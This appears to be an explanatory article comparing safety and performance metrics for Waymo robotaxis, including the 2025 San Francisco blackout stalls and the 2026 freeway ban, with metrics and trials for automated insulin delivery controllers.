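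Counts of completed and unfulfilled trips measure the service more directly. Sataua reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. For California, Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* compiles the company's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. In the last quarter of 2025, customers requested 3.9 million trips and Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of them, leaving about 175,000 unfulfilled. The fulfilled share had stayed between 95.0% and 95.9% all year. There were 7.1 collisions of any severity per 100,000 completed trips.

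A fulfilment rate counts a trip as fulfilled however long it takes. It leaves out people who never opened the app because Waymo doesn't serve their area, and it doesn't measure the effect on people outside the car, such as anyone stuck behind it.

### When a cautious stop creates the hazard

Stopping is usually the safest response when a controller is unsure, and it may delay a single car at a quiet junction by only a few seconds. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer.

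Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing with the CPUC. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and the remote workers fell behind. Some cars waited at intersections for confirmation, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage event, which is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the count also includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as waits in heavy traffic.

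San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figures suggest that this was the number of stops, not cars. In its filing, the city adds that its records can't fully show how the cars affected the emergency response.

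None of the three obstructions would appear in Waymo's crash rate. The company correctly says that its analysis includes the risk of another vehicle hitting a stopped Waymo, but the analysis doesn't count delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. Each car had followed a rule that makes sense for a single car. The hazard arose because hundreds of cars followed it at once and depended on the same group of remote workers.

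Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in such requests. It can also now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for help less often. The problem extended beyond that night. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters.

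Crash data give only indirect evidence about stopping. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that in 82 of the 186 crashes Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County that year, its car was stationary. Many of those cars may have been waiting at a red light. Across all five cities, Waymo's injury crashes were 96% below the benchmark at intersections but only 48% below it for rear-end crashes. Rear-end crashes made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those in the benchmark. The published totals don't separate out crashes in which the Waymo was in front or those in which it had stopped unexpectedly.

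California has begun to collect better data. The CPUC added stoppage events to its reporting requirements in 2024, although Hatlestad points out that Waymo redacts how long its stoppages last and where they happen. Under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies with driverless cars in commercial service must also send the department quarterly reports of immobilised vehicles and miles driven, with the first due by 30 September 2026. The state can then calculate immobilisations per million miles. The reports include no comparable human benchmark, so this rate would be most useful for comparing companies or following one company over time.

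### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that freeways had been open to Waymo's cars in five of its 13 operating areas.

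Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. In a test report, these incidents would count as violations without harm. The department judged them by the harm they could have caused, because the closures contained workers and equipment. It had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company's corrections had not solved the problem.

The 82% figure is therefore compatible with the department's declaration of an "imminent hazard". Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and incidents without a crash would not have changed even a freeway crash rate. Two recalls followed later in November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the one over closed freeway lanes.

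The crash rate also doesn't measure how the freeway pause affects passengers. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the pause could change the routes, length and cost of rides. Suppose a trip to the airport takes 25 minutes by freeway and 50 on city streets. During the pause, Waymo still records one request, one completed trip and, almost certainly, no crash. Only the journey time shows that the service has become worse. If the passenger drives instead, Waymo's crash rate per mile stays the same, although by Waymo's own figures driving on city streets is more dangerous than taking a Waymo.

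### Three shares of a day

Automated insulin delivery is for people with diabetes whose bodies make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, usually every five minutes, and a controller adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. Too much insulin causes low glucose, which can quickly lead to confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years and can cause a dangerous acute illness.

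Battelino, Danne and colleagues (2019) set out the standard measures in an international consensus, *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation*. Time in range is the share of readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). Time below range and time above range are the shares on either side. For most adults with diabetes, the targets are:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Target share of time | Per day |
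|---|---|---|
| Below 54 | under 1% | under 14 minutes |
| Below 70, including the above | under 4% | under 58 minutes |
| 70 to 180 | over 70% | over 16 hours 48 minutes |
| Above 180, including the row below | under 25% | under 6 hours |
| Above 250 | under 5% | under 72 minutes |

Time below range is the main safety measure and time in range the usual performance measure, although time in range also reflects protection from long-term harm. Because the three shares add up to 100%, a change in one must show up in the others:

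change in time in range = −(change in time below) − (change in time above)

Time in range and time below range can therefore both rise, as long as time above range falls by their combined increase. A controller that gives more insulin can easily have this effect. Suppose a person's readings follow a bell curve with an average of 170 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 50. A more aggressive controller lowers every reading by 30, and a third controller reaches the same lower average with smaller swings:

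| | Original | More insulin | More insulin, smaller swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 170 | 140 | 140 |
| Standard deviation (mg/dL) | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Time below 70 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| Time in range | 55.7% | 70.7% | 85.1% |
| Time above 180 | 42.1% | 21.2% | 12.7% |

The first controller misses the target for time in range by a wide margin. The second meets it, but its time below range is twice the limit. An advertisement that gave only time in range would show just the gain of 15 percentage points. The third controller improves time in range by almost 30 points with no increase in time below range, so it dominates the other two on these measures. Real glucose readings usually have a longer tail on the high side than a bell curve, so the exact shares would differ.

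### Trials of controllers that learn

In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024), Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to imitate an existing model predictive controller. Fifteen people with type 1 diabetes used each controller for 20 hours in a hotel, in random order. Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the original, and time below 70 mg/dL was 2.0% with the network and 1.8% with the original. The network needed about a sixth of the computation, which is useful in a small battery-powered device.

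The trial shows that the imitation was close under supervision. It can't show much about emergencies, because 15 people for 20 hours each is only 300 hours per controller, or about 12 days.

Reinforcement learning could in principle do better than the controller it learns from, but trying out doses on patients is dangerous. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, trained controllers on previously recorded data and tested them on 30 simulated patients. Time in range was 65.3%, up from 61.6% with the strongest baseline, and low glucose did not increase. Both figures are below the 70% target, and simulated patients respond more predictably than real ones.

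A much larger trial tested a pump that adapts its doses to each user, though its controller is not a neural network. In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022), 219 people used the device for 13 weeks while 107 others continued their usual treatment. Time in range was 11 percentage points higher with the device, and time below 54 mg/dL did not differ significantly between the groups.

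Severe episodes of low glucose were more frequent with the device, at 17.7 per 100 person-years compared with 10.8 with usual treatment. These rates imply about ten episodes in the device group and three in the other, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Time below range gives a more precise comparison, but it can be the same for ten brief dips as for one long one, and only the long one may leave a person unconscious.

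### Which measure takes priority

Diabetes specialists set targets that give priority to avoiding low glucose. For older people and others at high risk from it, the 2019 consensus accepts a lower target for time in range, 50% instead of 70%, in order to cut the permitted time below 70 mg/dL from 4% to 1%. The bionic pancreas trial applied the same priority in its statistical analysis. Its main outcome was a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months, but researchers also had to show that the device added no more than one percentage point to time below 54 mg/dL. This limit works much like a safety budget in reinforcement learning.

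Driverless cars have no equivalent set of targets. Waymo states that a lower crash rate than human drivers' does not prove its cars are safe enough. It decides whether they are through an internal safety case, a structured argument backed by test evidence. California put safety ahead of service when it barred Waymo from freeways, but it was responding to particular incidents and set no numerical threshold for letting the cars return. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The state's reporting rules for stopped cars also set no maximum number of stops.

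In a letter that EVwire quotes, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, argues that operators should also have to demonstrate through exercises that they are ready for major events before they deploy their cars. That would treat reliable service in an emergency as a safety requirement, since a car that can't move may block a vehicle that needs to get through.

Agreement is easier for insulin pumps partly because the same person benefits from good control and is harmed by low glucose, and can discuss the balance with a doctor. Robotaxis benefit their passengers but can burden other people, such as a patient whose ambulance they delay. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Futurism's *Beta Tested*, accepts that the benefits of robotaxis may outweigh such burdens but argues that people must first recognise that the burdens exist.
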